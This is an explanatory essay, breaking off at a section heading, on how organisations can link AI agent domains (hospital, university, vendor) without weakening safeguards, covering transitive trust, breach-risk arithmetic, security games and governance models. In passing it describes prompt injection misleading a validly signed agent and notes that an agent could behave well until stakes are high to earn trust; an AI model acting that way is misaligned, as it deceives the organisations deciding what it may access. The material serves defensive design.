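# Trust between AI domains: how organisations can share information, compute and agents without weakening their safeguards

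## What an AI domain is, and what it means for one to trust another

An AI domain is the set of agents, data and machines that one organisation governs under one set of rules. A hospital group's patient records, the servers that hold them and the software agents its staff use make up one domain. A university's computing cluster, with the agents that researchers run on it, is another. One domain trusts another when the people who run the first have made a standing decision to accept certain claims or requests from the second, for certain purposes. They usually do so because neither side has everything it needs. But once a second organisation's agents can reach the first's data or machines, the rules that protected them inside the first organisation may stop working.

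### Agents and principals

Here, an agent is a program built around a large language model that pursues a task in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. If an agent can't fetch a file one way, it may try another, whereas a conventional program follows the same steps every time. This makes agents useful, but it also means that nobody can list all their actions in advance.

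An agent should have a principal, meaning a person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. One agent may serve many principals in a day, so a log that records only the agent's name is little help in finding out why it opened a file. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) therefore requires an agent that acts for someone else to present two identities, its own and its principal's. The receiving organisation can then let an agent open a folder for one user and refuse the same agent when it acts for another. Delegation means passing on part of one's authority, whether to an agent or from one agent to the next, and the principal's identity has to be preserved at every such step.

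### Two definitions of a domain

The word "domain" was in use in computer security before anyone applied it to AI agents. The *security domain* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions, one of which requires only a security policy and a single authority to administer it. Two newer documents adapt the idea to agents, with quite different requirements.

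King and colleagues define a "trust domain" as "a bounded policy and governance scope" in which agents, identities and credentials (signed statements that identify an agent) fall under common administrative control or under federated trust agreements. The definition comes from an internet draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard. King and colleagues submitted it as individuals, last updated it on 15 March 2026 and gave it an expiry date of 16 September. A domain's boundary may follow a network, an application or a family of protocols, but two agents do not share a domain merely because they use the same protocol. The draft calls for a check of identity and permission at every interaction, even inside one domain. A credential from one domain is not trusted in another until somebody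 has explicitly set up that trust.

*DPL*, a self-published chapter by Kurishita, proposes "AI Domains", which are physical, logical or organisational perimeters inside which agents operate under unified policies. Each domain would enforce these policies with a local copy of the "Dynamic Policy Layer", Kurishita's design for overseeing AI models in real time. A "Federation of Ethical Agents" would govern the whole scheme, and a global network would look for rogue AI outside it. No agent would be allowed full autonomy in any domain. The rollout plan starts with a proof of concept.

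Both definitions describe a domain as a group of agents under common rules, but the two approaches differ in what organisations must do to connect. King and colleagues let each domain set its own rules and require it to settle a few matters, such as which credential issuers it relies on (its trust anchors) and how it withdraws a credential. Kurishita expects each organisation to adopt the same kind of oversight system and accept a common governing body, though the scheme allows for domains without the full version. A hospital and a university could meet King and colleagues' conditions with existing security tools, but Kurishita's would require them to adopt an untried system before they shared anything.

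King's definition is also loose, since a "trust domain" can include several organisations if they have a federated agreement. Limiting a domain to one organisation with one set of rules keeps it clear who is responsible for what. Organisations with a common agreement are then several joined domains, each with its own rules to defend.

### An invented example

Suppose three organisations want to find out whether software can spot diagnoses that doctors have missed. A hospital group supplies patient records, a university supplies time on its computing cluster, and a software company supplies a diagnostic agent. The company is the agent's home domain because it owns the agent and is responsible for it. The university and the hospital group are both host domains because the agent runs on the university's machines and reads the hospital group's records.

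Each party has a safeguard that it will not give up. The hospital group releases records only after its staff have removed the patients' identities. The university gives outside jobs no internet access while they run on the cluster. The company monitors its agent while it runs and lets nobody copy the agent's model.

A safeguard is any rule or mechanism that a domain uses to prevent, detect or limit harm. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* treats the word as a synonym for security controls, which include management constraints, staff vetting and the protection of buildings as well as software features. In AI, safeguards also include the monitoring of agents and the refusals that developers train into a model. The hospital's rule about identities is a safeguard even if a clerk applies it by hand.

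### Direction, purpose and time

NIST defines a *trust relationship* as the policies that govern how entities in differing domains honour each other's authorisations. Under complete trust, a domain acts on any statement from the other, while under limited trust it accepts only statements within a specific range. For example, the university might accept the company's statement that a job belongs to the company but ignore its statement that the job needs the internet.

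Trust also has a direction, and the terms for it run opposite to what most people expect. In describing Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines, *What Are Domain and Forest Trusts?* calls the domain that owns a resource the "trusting" domain and the one whose users want access the "trusted" domain. If the university trusts the company, the company's agent can use the university's cluster, but the university's researchers get no access to the company's systems. Two-way trust consists of two one-way relationships, which are worth deciding on separately.

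Even then, trust does not amount to access. In Microsoft's system, a trust lets one domain accept an identity validated by another, but the machine that holds a file still applies its own list of who may open it. If an administrator sets up the trust without checking these lists, permissions granted to "all authenticated users" may now include another organisation's staff.

Limits on purpose and time narrow the relationship further. King and colleagues recommend credentials that last hours or days, and access tokens (the passes that open a particular resource) that last minutes to hours. A token for one task must not work for an unrelated one unless policy explicitly allows it. NIST also lists an older arrangement as a trust relationship, in which accounts on two machines hold a pair of matching keys. Those keys still give access after the project has ended and the person who installed them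 has left. A decision to trust another domain can stand for years, provided the permissions granted under it expire quickly.

### Why a chain of trust gives away the choice of partners

Trust is transitive when A accepts C because A trusts B and B trusts C. In this example, A is the hospital group, B is the university, and C is a start-up, also invented, that rents idle processors on the cluster at night. The hospital group trusts the university, whose security rules it has read, and the university trusts the start-up. An agent belonging to the start-up then sends the hospital group a request.

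If the hospital's trust in the university is non-transitive, the start-up's request fails because the hospital has no relationship with the start-up. If the trust is transitive, the hospital's software finds a path through the university and accepts the start-up's identity, even though nobody at the hospital has checked the start-up. The university can also add other tenants without telling the hospital.

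The university may have been careful when it vetted the start-up, but it was checking for the damage a tenant can do to a cluster, where the worst outcome might be a crashed machine. The hospital would have vetted the start-up for access to medical data. If the hospital later becomes worried about the start-up, it can't remove it from its own list of partners, because the start-up isn't on that list. Unless the hospital can set up a special block, it has to cut off the university.

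Transitive trust can quickly open a domain to many organisations it didn't choose. If every domain accepts transitive trust and has five partners, none of them in common, each domain is open to the five partners it chose, 20 more organisations at the second step and 80 at the third, for a total of 105.

*Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper on cryptography in commercial settings, uses the term "unintensional transitivity" for cases where B can in effect add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, calls involuntary transitivity corrosive because it takes away people's control over the risks they run, and even their knowledge of those risks. On this view, trust is a substitute for certain knowledge, and the less trust a system demands from its users, the better.

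Transitive trust is useful where one organisation runs all the domains. Active Directory groups domains into "forests", and every domain in a forest trusts every other by default. Trust between forests is more limited. Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory* gives the example of three forests in which the first and second trust each other, as do the second and third. Users in the first still cannot reach the third unless an administrator creates a separate trust between those two forests. However, if a partner adds a domain to its own forest, the existing trust covers the new domain automatically.

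Agents make trust between domains harder to establish because they pass on tasks as well as identities. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the "transitive delegation problem", in which an action at the end of a long chain of delegation can pass every identity check yet no longer be connected to what the principal authorised. For instance, an agent given the subtask of summarising a file should not inherit the power to change it.

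### Knowing who an agent is, and knowing how it will behave

Most mechanisms for joining domains establish identity. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a design in which each organisation has an authority that issues certificates only to its own agents. Before the first request, the two organisations need to exchange only the public keys of these authorities. When an agent from the first organisation sends a request, the second checks the agent's signature and confirms that the first organisation's authority issued the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the second organisation has not revoked the first.

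A request that passes all these tests comes from the agent it claims to come from, but that agent may still misbehave. For example, someone may have planted text in a document that the agent read, and the agent may have wrongly treated that text as instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). Its requests would still carry a valid signature. Attestation, which is signed evidence of the software running on a machine, helps a little by showing that an agent runs an approved model with approved tools. But an approved model can still make mistakes or follow planted instructions.

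Reid and colleagues distinguish trust, a stance that one actor takes towards another, from trustworthiness, the property that warrants it. They list three grounds for trust. An organisation may know the other party directly, a third party may vouch for it, or the organisation may infer trustworthiness from past behaviour. An agent can manipulate that last kind of evidence by behaving well until the stakes are high.

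A domain that sends an agent to another domain can summarise the evidence about it as a trust score. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that sending a bare score across a company boundary is worse than sending nothing if the receiver naively believes it, and that a system that cannot assess the score for itself should refuse to act on it. This seems right, because an agent may have earned its score by booking appointments, which is poor evidence of how it handles medical records. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), a conceptual study, proposes sending evidence tied to a named agent, task, action and recipient, which the receiving domain verifies under its own policy. This takes more work than sending a score, but it gives the recipient something to check.

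### From pairs of domains to common rules

Every pair of organisations could avoid the dangers of chains by making its own arrangement, but three organisations would need three arrangements and 20 would need 190. Scientists faced this problem a generation ago in grid computing, which let laboratories pool their machines and data. In 2001 Foster, Kesselman and Tuecke, in *The Anatomy of the Grid*, defined a "virtual organisation" as a set of individuals or institutions that share resources under clear rules about what they share, who may use it and on what conditions. One of their examples was the thousands of physicists who would analyse data from a detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. They assumed "mutually distrustful participants", some with no earlier relationship, and insisted that each institution keep ultimate control over its own resources. They proposed a common set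 of protocols so that a newcomer would not have to negotiate a separate technical arrangement with every member. Much of this carries over to AI domains, and NIST took its definition of a trust relationship from a grid glossary. However, grid computing did not have to handle visiting programs that decide their next step as they run.

Reid and colleagues sort today's possibilities into three tiers, according to the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents that interact.

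- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations run agents in a shared setting under common rules, and none controls the whole. Each can stop its own agents, but has to rely on the agreement for everyone else's.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The default stance is distrust, and whatever common rules exist are ones that participants have adopted voluntarily.

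An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are. An organisation here can also be a division of a company, so two divisions with separate rules and divergent interests may need a federated arrangement too.

A federated framework has two layers. The agreement layer sets out the participants' obligations, conditions on how they configure their agents, how they handle disputes and who pays for damage. The infrastructure layer is the shared medium through which the agents interact, including message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The framework needs both layers. A contract cannot stop an agent while it is acting, and once data has reached another organisation, the sender cannot retrieve it without that organisation's help. Software can reject a malformed message, but it cannot settle who owes compensation. Even a well-formed message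 can mislead. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" may mean different things to two organisations.

Federated frameworks also differ in who sets the rules and whether the participants share the same goals. The examples below come from Reid and colleagues.

| | Interests coincide | Interests diverge |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants set the rules together** | Thirteen banks, in a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, improved fraud detection by sharing patterns and withholding customer data | A buyer's procurement agent bargains with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement |
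| **A mediating party sets the rules** | Trusted customers' agents use a company's service agent under the company's terms | Retailers' pricing agents compete in a marketplace that Amazon governs |

Some of these cases are still partly hypothetical. In procurement, buyers including Walmart already use agents, but the suppliers they negotiate with are human. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare even within single organisations. Their account of federated governance is therefore partly a forecast of what will go wrong, and their list of failures relies on laboratory studies and analogies with human institutions.

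The invented hospital project belongs in the upper row because the three parties would write their own rules. Its column is less certain. All three want the agent to find missed diagnoses, but the company also wants to learn from the records to sell a better product, the hospital group wants to keep that value for itself, and the university wants its cluster back as soon as its own researchers need it.

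## Deciding what to share and what the link will cost

The three parties in the invented hospital project want different things, so they first work out what each needs from the others. Someone in each organisation lists every resource that would cross a boundary, noting who needs it, for what task and in which direction it would move. They also record the worst way anyone could misuse it and a narrower arrangement that might do instead. The finished list might look like this.

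| Resource | From and to | Task | Worst misuse | Narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Hospital group to the company's agent | Find missed diagnoses | Someone works out who the patients are and publishes their records | Records for one disease at a time |
| Disease figures | Hospital group to the company | Check the agent's error rate | The company copies the whole database to get a few numbers | The hospital does the counting and sends the totals |
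| Cluster time | University to the company | Run the agent | An intruder uses the company's account to attack other researchers' jobs | A job queue instead of an account |
| Activity logs | University to the company | Monitor the agent | Passages from patient records leave with the logs | Logs of the agent's actions, without the text it read |
| Findings | Agent to the hospital group | Let doctors review cases | A wrong finding enters a patient's record and leads to needless treatment | A list for a doctor to check, with no power to edit records |

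If the agent quotes a patient's record while it works, the company receives the quotation in the logs. This is easy to miss because monitoring is a safeguard, and few people think of it as sharing data.

The entry for worst misuse should cover everything the permissions would allow if a thief had the partner's credentials or planted text had misled the agent. This may be far more than the task requires. If an agent needs 500 records but its account can open two million, the worst misuse involves all two million.

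Partners often ask for data when they need only an answer. The company can check its agent's error rate with a table of totals, much as the banks in the Swift trial shared fraud patterns and withheld customer data. Similarly, a job queue can replace an account on the cluster. An account lets its holder log in and look around, whereas a queue only runs submitted jobs and returns the results. With a queue, the company can't log in to repair a crashed job, and someone at the university has to run the queue. Still, if the narrower option is enough for the task, anyone who wants the wider one should have to give a better reason than "we might need it later".

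### Estimating the added risk

A link adds risk because a partner's breach can become one's own. Four quantities give a rough idea of how much:

- **p** is the chance that a breach starts inside the domain within a year.
- **q** is the chance that a given partner suffers a breach in that year.
- **r** is the chance that a partner's breach crosses the link.
- **n** is the number of partners.

A given partner passes on a breach with probability qr and spares the domain with probability 1 − qr. If the partners' breaches are independent of one another, the domain escapes all of them with probability (1 − qr)ⁿ. It also has to avoid a breach of its own, so

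Total risk = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − qr)ⁿ

Suppose that p is 2% and q is 5%.

| Partners | Total risk if r = 20% | Total risk if r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Ten | 11.4% | 3.0% |

At the higher value of r, each new partner adds about one percentage point of risk, which may seem tolerable each time someone proposes one. With ten partners, however, most of the domain's risk comes from them. If the domain cuts r to 2%, ten partners add only as much risk as one did before. The domain can lower r itself by using the narrower arrangements in the inventory, whereas it can only ask its partners to lower q.

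These figures are probably too low for a real hospital. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which analyses publicly known incidents from 2008 to 2024, puts the chance that a typical firm has a significant security incident within a year at 9.3%, and 9.1% in healthcare. If p is 9.1%, q is 9.3% and r is 20%, total risk is 10.8% with one partner and 24.7% with ten. These totals are still rough, because the published rates include incidents that arrived through partners, which p should leave out. The value of r depends on the particular link, so an industry average would be little help. The best way to estimate it is to ask what a thief with the partner's credentials could reach, and to use a range.

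Multiplying the added risk by the loss from an incident gives an expected yearly cost. Cyentia Institute puts the median loss at almost $3 million per incident, and at $32 million for more extreme incidents. In the first example, one partner at r = 20% adds 0.98 percentage points of risk, which comes to about $29,000 a year at the median loss and $314,000 at the extreme one. The hospital should also add the wages of whoever runs the link. Both figures cover only the organisation's own losses, not the harm to patients whose records appear online.

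### When partners fail together

The formula treats partners' breaches as independent, which is wrong if they rely on the same supplier. Suppose ten partners share a supplier, and each partner's 5% chance of a breach comes entirely from a breach at that supplier. In a given year, either all ten suffer a breach or none does. Total risk then falls from 11.4% to 6.4%, because the breaches are concentrated in fewer years. But the chance that three or more partners pass on a breach in the same year rises from about 0.01% to 1.6%. A hospital that planned to rely on one partner while another recovered might lose both.

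The supplier may also serve the hospital directly, in which case cutting off the partners would not remove the danger. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) describes how thieves used stolen access tokens for Salesloft Drift, a sales chatbot, to breach the security company Zscaler without directly compromising its own infrastructure. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 48% of breaches to the third-party supply chain, after a 60% rise. An earlier edition of the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents to hit several organisations. The median incident spread to 31 organisations beyond the first, and the largest to 800. The damage spread most often through an aggregator, a firm that holds data from many others.

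A model shared by several partners' agents is another common cause of failure. If ten partners build their agents on the same model, planted text that misleads one agent may well mislead the rest, even if the partners have nothing else in common. The inventory should therefore record each partner's model and main suppliers. A simple correction to the formula is to enter a shared supplier as another partner, with its own q and r, and remove its share of the risk from every other partner's q.

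### Why one side's protection depends on the other's

So far q has been fixed, but partners choose how much to spend on security, and their choices depend on what they expect of each other. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this as a game between airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it.

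The same game applies to two AI domains, though the numbers here differ from Kunreuther and Heal's. Each domain would lose 1,000 from a breach. Without protection, a domain has a 0.1 chance of a breach that starts inside it and a 0.2 chance of passing one to its partner. Protection costs 90 and removes both risks, but it does not stop a breach that arrives from the partner. The table gives one domain's expected cost.

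| | Partner protects itself | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain protects itself** | 90 | 290 |
| **Domain does not** | 100 | 280 |

If its partner protects itself, a domain that spends 90 on protection saves 100, so the spending is worthwhile. If the partner doesn't, the domain saves only 80, because a fifth of the time the partner's breach would have done the damage anyway. Each domain therefore protects itself only if it expects the other to. There are two stable outcomes: both protect themselves and pay 90 each, or neither does and each has an expected cost of 280. Both domains would prefer the first outcome, but if neither is protected, a domain that protects itself alone ends up worse off.

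This depends on Kunreuther and Heal's stated assumption that several breaches do no more harm than one. The assumption is about right for patient records, because once one thief has published them, a second can do little more harm. It fails for attacks that shut down a hospital's machines, because each shutdown costs money. If losses add up, protection always saves 100, so each domain buys it whatever the other does.

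More partners make the problem worse. In the computer-network version of the game, one unprotected machine can infect all the others. With nine unprotected partners, the protection that costs 90 is worth only about 13, because a breach will very probably come through one of them anyway. The effect is weaker for airlines because a bomb explodes only once. Linked AI domains seem closer to the network, since an attacker can reuse the same planted text against every partner.

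What a minimum-safeguard clause needs to do depends on the cost of protection.

| Cost of protection | What each domain does if left alone | What the agreement has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Protects itself regardless | Nothing |
| 80 to 100 | Protects itself only if the partner does | Show each side that the other has done so |
| 100 to 280 | Does not protect itself | Oblige both, with inspections and penalties |
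| Above 280 | Does not protect itself | Find a cheaper safeguard or a narrower link |

When protection costs between 80 and 100, neither side has a reason to cheat once it believes the other will protect itself, so proof of protection is enough. At a cost of 90, a penalty of just over 10 would make protection worthwhile even with an unprotected partner. Between 100 and 280, both sides gain if both protect themselves, but each would gain more if only the other did, so a promise alone gives little assurance.

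Narrowing the link also helps. If the chance of passing on a breach falls from 0.2 to 0.02, protection is worth 98 even when the partner has none, so both domains will pay 90 for it without any clause. Liability for damage could have a similar effect in theory, though Kunreuther and Heal point out that it is hard to prove where a loss began. Investigators of the Lockerbie bombing, for example, needed many months to trace the bag. Where members differ, investment by a few may persuade the others to invest too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping.

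### What happened when hospitals joined exchanges

Minimum safeguards may also lower p, the risk that starts within the domain itself. In the first example above, a domain that halved p from 2% to 1% because of its partner's demands would have a total risk of 1.99%, slightly less than before it joined anyone. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether this happened at the many American hospitals that joined health information exchanges, which pass patient records between providers.

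Wattal and colleagues, in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure*, followed more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015 and found that joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. Members also adopted more security applications. The reduction in breaches was larger in states with security laws for exchanges. Zhang and Pang note in a 2019 version that exchanges require hospitals to put strong IT governance in place, which would explain the result.

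*Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk* (2023) compared 4,936 hospitals from 2010 to 2017 and found that the probability of an IT breach was 0.672 percentage points higher three years after a hospital began exchanging records. Hospitals that exchanged data with outside providers had a higher long-term risk, while those that exchanged it with inside providers had no significant increase.

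The two findings conflict less than they appear to. An earlier version of *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure* found the improvement in breaches that involved insiders or illegal access to IT systems, and no significant effect on breaches by outsiders. Perhaps an exchange's rules improved hospitals' internal security while its connections left them more exposed to failures at other organisations, which may take years to show. Neither study could assign hospitals to exchanges at random, and neither involved AI agents. Still, the findings give a good reason to join a sharing arrangement only with safeguards attached, and not to assume that those safeguards will cover the link itself.

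### Sharing warnings, and why members hold them back

Partners can also share information about security, such as reports of attacks and the defences that worked. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. When one shares what it learns, part of its spending protects the other too. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. If each firm would spend $100 alone and each shares half of what it learns, each needs to spend only about $67 for the same security.

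In this model, sharing always saves members money but doesn't always make them safer. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, sharing leads a firm to cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still gains because the saving is larger than the extra expected loss. A hospital's patients might be worse off, since the hospital keeps the saving and they bear part of the loss.

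All this assumes that somebody can make the firms share. If each decides for itself, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares anything, even though sending a report costs nothing in the model. A firm that receives help cuts its own spending and then has less to offer in return, so a firm that gives more gets less back. Real firms have other reasons not to share, such as protecting their reputation and the fear of helping a competitor. Even if sharing is compulsory, firms spend too little, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other.

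Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the others' losses, minus the losses those others would expect if everybody behaved ideally. Every member then has a reason to treat the others' losses as its own, and if all behave ideally, the payments should cancel out on average. The scheme is demanding because the organiser would have to know every member's losses and how each member's spending affects its risk. Simpler remedies rely on reciprocity. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers* argues that firms keep sharing when information flows in both directions and is relevant enough to act on. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015) adds that informal networks can discourage free-riding by excluding "takers", who receive information but never share it.

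The evidence on this kind of sharing is limited. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% told one of the industry centres set up to receive such reports. *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry* (Yang, Kwon and Lee, 2020) found that an American law to encourage sharing affected security firms differently depending on their size, but this doesn't show whether anyone became safer. The hospitals that joined exchanges adopted more security applications, whereas the model would predict lower spending. However, they were exchanging patient records under rules about IT governance, so their experience is only an approximate test of the model.

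Linked domains have a selfish reason to warn each other, because a breach at one can spread to the other. The firms in the model lack this reason, since neither firm's losses depend on whether the other suffers a breach. If planted text misleads the diagnostic agent at the invented hospital, warning the university may prevent a breach there that would otherwise come back to the hospital through the link. This incentive weakens as r falls, so partners with a narrow link may need a rule that anyone who stops sending warnings also stops receiving them.

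### Signs that the answer should be no

If the inventory turns up no task that needs a resource, the organisation should not share it. Nor should it share a resource whose worst misuse would be both permanent and intolerable, even if that misuse is unlikely. Multiplying a low probability by a sum of money can make a disaster look like a modest annual cost. If the hospital could not accept the publication of a set of records under any circumstances, it should keep them on its own systems and answer questions about them instead.

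A partner's secrecy is another bad sign. If the company won't say which suppliers its agent relies on, or won't let the hospital check how far a breach could spread, the hospital has no basis for a low value of r and should set it at 100%. In the first example, one partner then raises total risk from 2% to 6.9%, and the project has to be valuable enough to justify that increase.

The parties should also refuse a link that requires one of them to drop a safeguard it has said it will keep, even for a pilot, because such exceptions tend to remain after the pilot ends. If the diagnostic agent turns out to need internet access, which the university denies to outside jobs, the company can change the agent or run it elsewhere.

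Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify the limits of what they can control alone before they decide whether to deploy. If the partner alone could stop the worst misuse but has not committed to doing so, the hospital would be relying on the partner's goodwill. The hospital should also ask what would happen if it had to cut the link tomorrow. If doctors could no longer treat patients without the agent, the hospital would hesitate to disconnect it even during a breach, so it needs another way to do the work in place before it connects.

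## Choosing what the trust rests on: a contract, an industry scheme or a consortium

Once the hypothetical hospital group has finished its inventory, accepted the risk and decided to go ahead, it still needs a reason to believe that its partners will keep their safeguards. The game between two domains showed that a promise alone gives little assurance when protection is expensive, so someone has to inspect the partners and penalise any that cheat.

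The hospital could look for this in four kinds of arrangement. It could sign a contract with each partner, use a scheme that a platform or payment network runs, join an industry body whose members accept a common rulebook, or join a consortium whose members jointly govern shared work.

| | Contract between two parties | Platform or payment scheme | Industry body | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
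| **Who writes the rules?** | The two parties | The operator | The body's staff and members | The members, by vote |
| **Who admits members?** | Each party picks its partner | The operator | The board or existing members | The members, by vote |
| **Who checks?** | Each party, or an auditor it pays | The operator | Often only the member itself | The members, or staff they appoint |
| **What is the sanction?** | Damages, or an end to the contract | Fines or exclusion | Expulsion | Suspension or expulsion |
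| **How does it scale?** | One contract for each pair | One accession for each member | One accession for each member | One accession each, but decisions get slower |
| **How does a member leave?** | It gives notice to one partner | It closes its account and loses everyone it reached through the scheme | It resigns and keeps what it has learned | It withdraws its resources on agreed terms |

These are typical answers, and many real arrangements are mixtures.

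### Contracts, and how many a group needs

A contract lets each party set terms that fit its own safeguards, and the law sometimes adds duties of its own. In the United States, a hospital must have a written contract with any outside firm that handles identifiable patient records on its behalf. The firm must report breaches to the hospital, and federal regulators can penalise the firm directly. The invented hospital removes patients' identities first, so those rules may not cover its records. If they don't, its contract would have to create the duties itself.

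The hospital also has to do its own checking, and damages come only after the harm. If a court awards it $10 million against a start-up with $1 million in the bank, the hospital will not collect the other $9 million unless the start-up is insured.

The number of contracts grows quickly as a group expands. If every pair of organisations in a group of n signs a contract, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 contracts. Ten organisations need 45, and an eleventh adds ten more. Under one common agreement, each organisation signs only once, whatever the size of the group.

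This comparison overstates the advantage of the common agreement because it omits the work of drafting it. Suppose that a contract takes one unit of lawyers' time, drafting a common agreement takes 20 and each accession takes 0.2. Contracts then take slightly less time for seven members (21 units against 21.4), but the common agreement takes less for eight (21.6 against 28). Also, not every pair needs a link. A hospital with nine suppliers that never deal with one another needs nine contracts, not 45.

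Changing the rules is also harder with contracts, since one new safeguard could mean 45 renegotiations. A common agreement can be changed with one decision, but the members have to agree on how to make it. If every member must consent, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, a proposal passes 60% of the time with ten members and 8% of the time with 50. Majority voting avoids the deadlock, but a majority could then vote for a weaker safeguard than the hospital will accept. The common rules should therefore be a minimum that any member may exceed in its own domain.

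### Schemes with an operator

A shop can accept a card issued by a foreign bank it has never heard of because both have agreed to the card network's rules, directly or through another bank. If the shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the shop's bank, which then has a reason to pass on the fine or drop the shop.

Card networks have begun to extend this arrangement to agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to be registered and verified before they can pay on a customer's behalf. Card networks also have long-standing rules for disputed payments that they can build on to handle cases where an agent buys the wrong thing, although they wrote most of those rules for purchases that people make themselves.

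Phone platforms can play a similar role. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has adopted A2A, a common protocol for messages between agents, to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to integrate with such assistants, so that a user can start a call through one. A platform's maker can set the same terms for everyone, instead of each assistant and app negotiating its own connection.

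An operator can enforce its rules if members can't do business without it. The best evidence comes from the web, where certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Authorities and browser makers vote together on baseline rules, but each browser maker decides which authorities its browser will trust.

On 27 June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Google later moved the cut-off from 31 October to 11 November, and Mozilla chose 30 November for Firefox. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, which gave websites time to switch. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor.

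Browser makers had acted much faster in 2011, when an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. They began blocking DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt before the end of September. An AI scheme needs one procedure for phasing out careless members and another for cutting off compromised members at once, even if honest users lose service.

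The Entrust case also depended on evidence. Authorities must publish reports of their own failures, so outsiders could judge whether Google's decision was fair. This matters because Google also issues certificates, and members have little recourse against an operator that competes with them.

An operator also looks mainly for the risks it bears itself. A card network would check an agent for fraud, but that check would reveal little about how the agent treats medical records. If the hospital relied on it, it would be making the same mistake as when it relied on the university's vetting of the start-up.

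### An industry body: the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by large AI developers to work on safety and security. In March 2025 it announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories of information that members can share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as the methods of people trying to break in; and worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Only members can take part. There were still six in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director named them to a congressional subcommittee as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026,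 *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and repairing safeguards. A firm that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may use the information to fix its own model, but using it in a sales pitch against the rival would fall outside the list.

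Members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gives no figures that would let an outsider judge them. It has not published the full agreement, and its public descriptions mention no outside inspector and no penalty for a member that withholds information.

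In Gordon and colleagues' model, two firms share nothing unless someone makes them, yet these companies do share. The Forum attributes this to a narrow scope, which brings together the teams that have to fix the problems and gives them information they can use. It also warns that firms will share less if taking part exposes them to legal duties to report incidents. A hospital network could copy this approach by keeping a confidential channel for near misses separate from the formal reports it owes to regulators.

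Self-interest probably helps as well. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described how the three companies use the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a cheaper model on their models' outputs without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies have a safety reason to cooperate because, as Meserole points out, the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards. But they also have a financial reason, since US officials estimate that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. Members who share warnings about a common threat haven't yet shown that they would share information that could embarrass or harm them.

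A hospital can therefore get warnings from such a body, but little assurance about any one member's behaviour, because nobody appears to inspect the members and the hospital has no rights under their agreement.

### A consortium: research identity federations

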